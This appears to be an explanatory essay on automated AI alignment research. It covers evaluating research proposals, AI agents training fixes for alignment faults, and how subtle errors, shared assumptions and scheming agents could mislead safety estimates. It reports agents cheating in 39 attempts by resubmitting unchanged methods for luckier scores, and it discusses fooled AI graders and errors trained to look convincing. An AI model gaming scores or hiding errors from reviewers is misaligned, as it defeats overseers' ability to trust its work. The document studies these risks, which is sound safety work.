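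### Agreeing with people who may be wrong

If the researchers' mistakes were independent, their agreement would say something about their accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher has the same chance q of choosing it. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 77% corresponds to q = 87%. On the same assumptions, a model that agrees with the researchers 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time. A perfect model would agree with them only 87% of the time, because they are wrong the other 13%.

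But researchers can also agree because they share a mistake. If all ten overrated a fashionable technique, they would choose the same wrong proposals, and a model that avoided the mistake would score lower. The ten could plausibly share assumptions, because they came from one fellowship programme and one research centre in a small field.

This makes a score below chance hard to interpret. With so few pairs, it may be bad luck. But a model that reliably scores below chance isn't guessing, because its reversed choices would match the researchers' more often than not. It may be rewarding something irrelevant, as earlier models did when they focused on the question, or detecting merits that the researchers miss, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

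Other standards also have problems. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations, but its creators suspect that this is a flawed measure of good research. Citations also partly reflect what other researchers approve of. Carrying out the proposals would be more informative, but it would take a lot of time. The fellowship proposals used as a starting point were each for four months' work by one or two people, so fifty projects of that size would take at least 16 years of one person's time. Even a successful experiment might do little to make future AI systems safer.

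A model that predicted experts' choices well could give feedback when the experts were busy, but it would also repeat their mistakes.

### Failures that benchmarks already measure

Judging proposals in advance matters less when researchers can test them quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

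On each benchmark, a method's score is how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closes, as a percentage. The researchers combined these scores using their geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one score is low. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. An agent therefore could not do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

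The best method for each fault closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement did not carry over to an unseen benchmark when the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

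Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than chance on TASTE. The two results are compatible, because an agent that cannot tell which of two ideas is better can still succeed by trying both and measuring which works better. This approach fails when an experiment takes months or nobody knows what to measure.

People still had to decide which faults to study and which benchmarks to trust. Some of the benchmarks use AI models as graders, and earlier sections showed that such graders can be fooled. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from those 39 attempts.

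Measured results also need interpretation. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the measures often did not capture the purpose of the task. Each project produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions.

### How errors could pass unseen

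Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly in response to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. The research ends with an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the research.

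One reason is that researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about real use. Experts can be wrong about such questions for a long time. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In AI safety, researchers might discover a mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system.

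Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose people think an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how the agent works, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results are not evidence either way. If the theory is wrong, the chance of scheming is still 50%, so the overall chance is about 5%. Every paper may have reported its experiment correctly, and more papers based on the same theory would hardly change the figure.

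Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to spot in research done by AI agents, partly because developers train the agents to win human approval. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones will find 76 of the 100. If training removes the errors they found, 8 obvious and 16 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers would catch only about 10 of those 24.

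The research in this example has improved, even though reviewers now miss most of its errors. Whether AI research would contain more hidden errors than human research depends on how many subtle errors it starts with, and on whether training also teaches agents to make errors more convincing. Bowkis and colleagues say training could have this effect, but do not measure it. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model could see what the test was for.

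They do not think debate solves the problem yet, although one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original proposal for it. Debaters could break a safety claim into smaller questions, but people would still have to judge things such as how much an experiment on a specially built model reveals about a different one. Existing methods also lack a satisfactory way to recombine answers whose errors are linked.

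Readers raised several objections in the comments on a LessWrong summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. One reader expected people to notice that some AI research was poor and to trust all AI research less as a result. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade people only as much as thousands of human-written ones, so the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

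That would help, but the discount has to apply to the whole body of work. In the example above, suppose readers treat each result as 1.5 times as likely if the agent is not scheming, instead of three times. Ten papers would still lower their estimate of the probability of scheming to 1.7%, and twenty to 0.03%, when the right figure is about 5%. To choose a better discount, readers would need to know which papers share a weakness.

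Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, argued that part of the problem is easier to check than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure whether their tests covered the situations that matter and whether the system behaved well in them. The commenter accepted that these measurements do not show whether a test is relevant to safety, or how to combine linked evidence.

A third commenter thought the paper might be underestimating the difficulty. According to this commenter, aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had checked the automation against its specification, but it took researchers from outside the field to ask whether this was the right test of safety.

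### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, by contrast, people can sometimes verify a result that few of them could judge by reading it. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was among the most famous open problems in mathematics until AI helped prove it in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the proof came via Claude and is written for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

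To use Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A thousand-step argument with one false step, which could defeat an honest debater, would fail this check. Confident wording makes no difference, and nobody has to trust the author or understand the proof. Lang and Forré's rater would no longer have to look for the flaw in an attempted proof.

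People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. It says that wherever the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. The simplest definition of the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

but this works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function is never zero there. Suppose someone used this definition and wrote the theorem to cover only those inputs. Lean would accept a proof, because there would be no zeros to check, but the theorem would say nothing about the Riemann hypothesis.

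The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If the author forgot to exclude −2, −4 and the rest, the statement would be false and could have no valid proof. Reviewers therefore need to look especially for statements that are too weak, and for extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This check takes mathematical training, but much less than finding or following the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof.

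In AI safety, the hard part of a formal proof is writing the statement to be proved. A proof that a model will never deceive its users would first need a definition of deception that covers every case people care about, and reviewers would have to judge that definition without an answer key.
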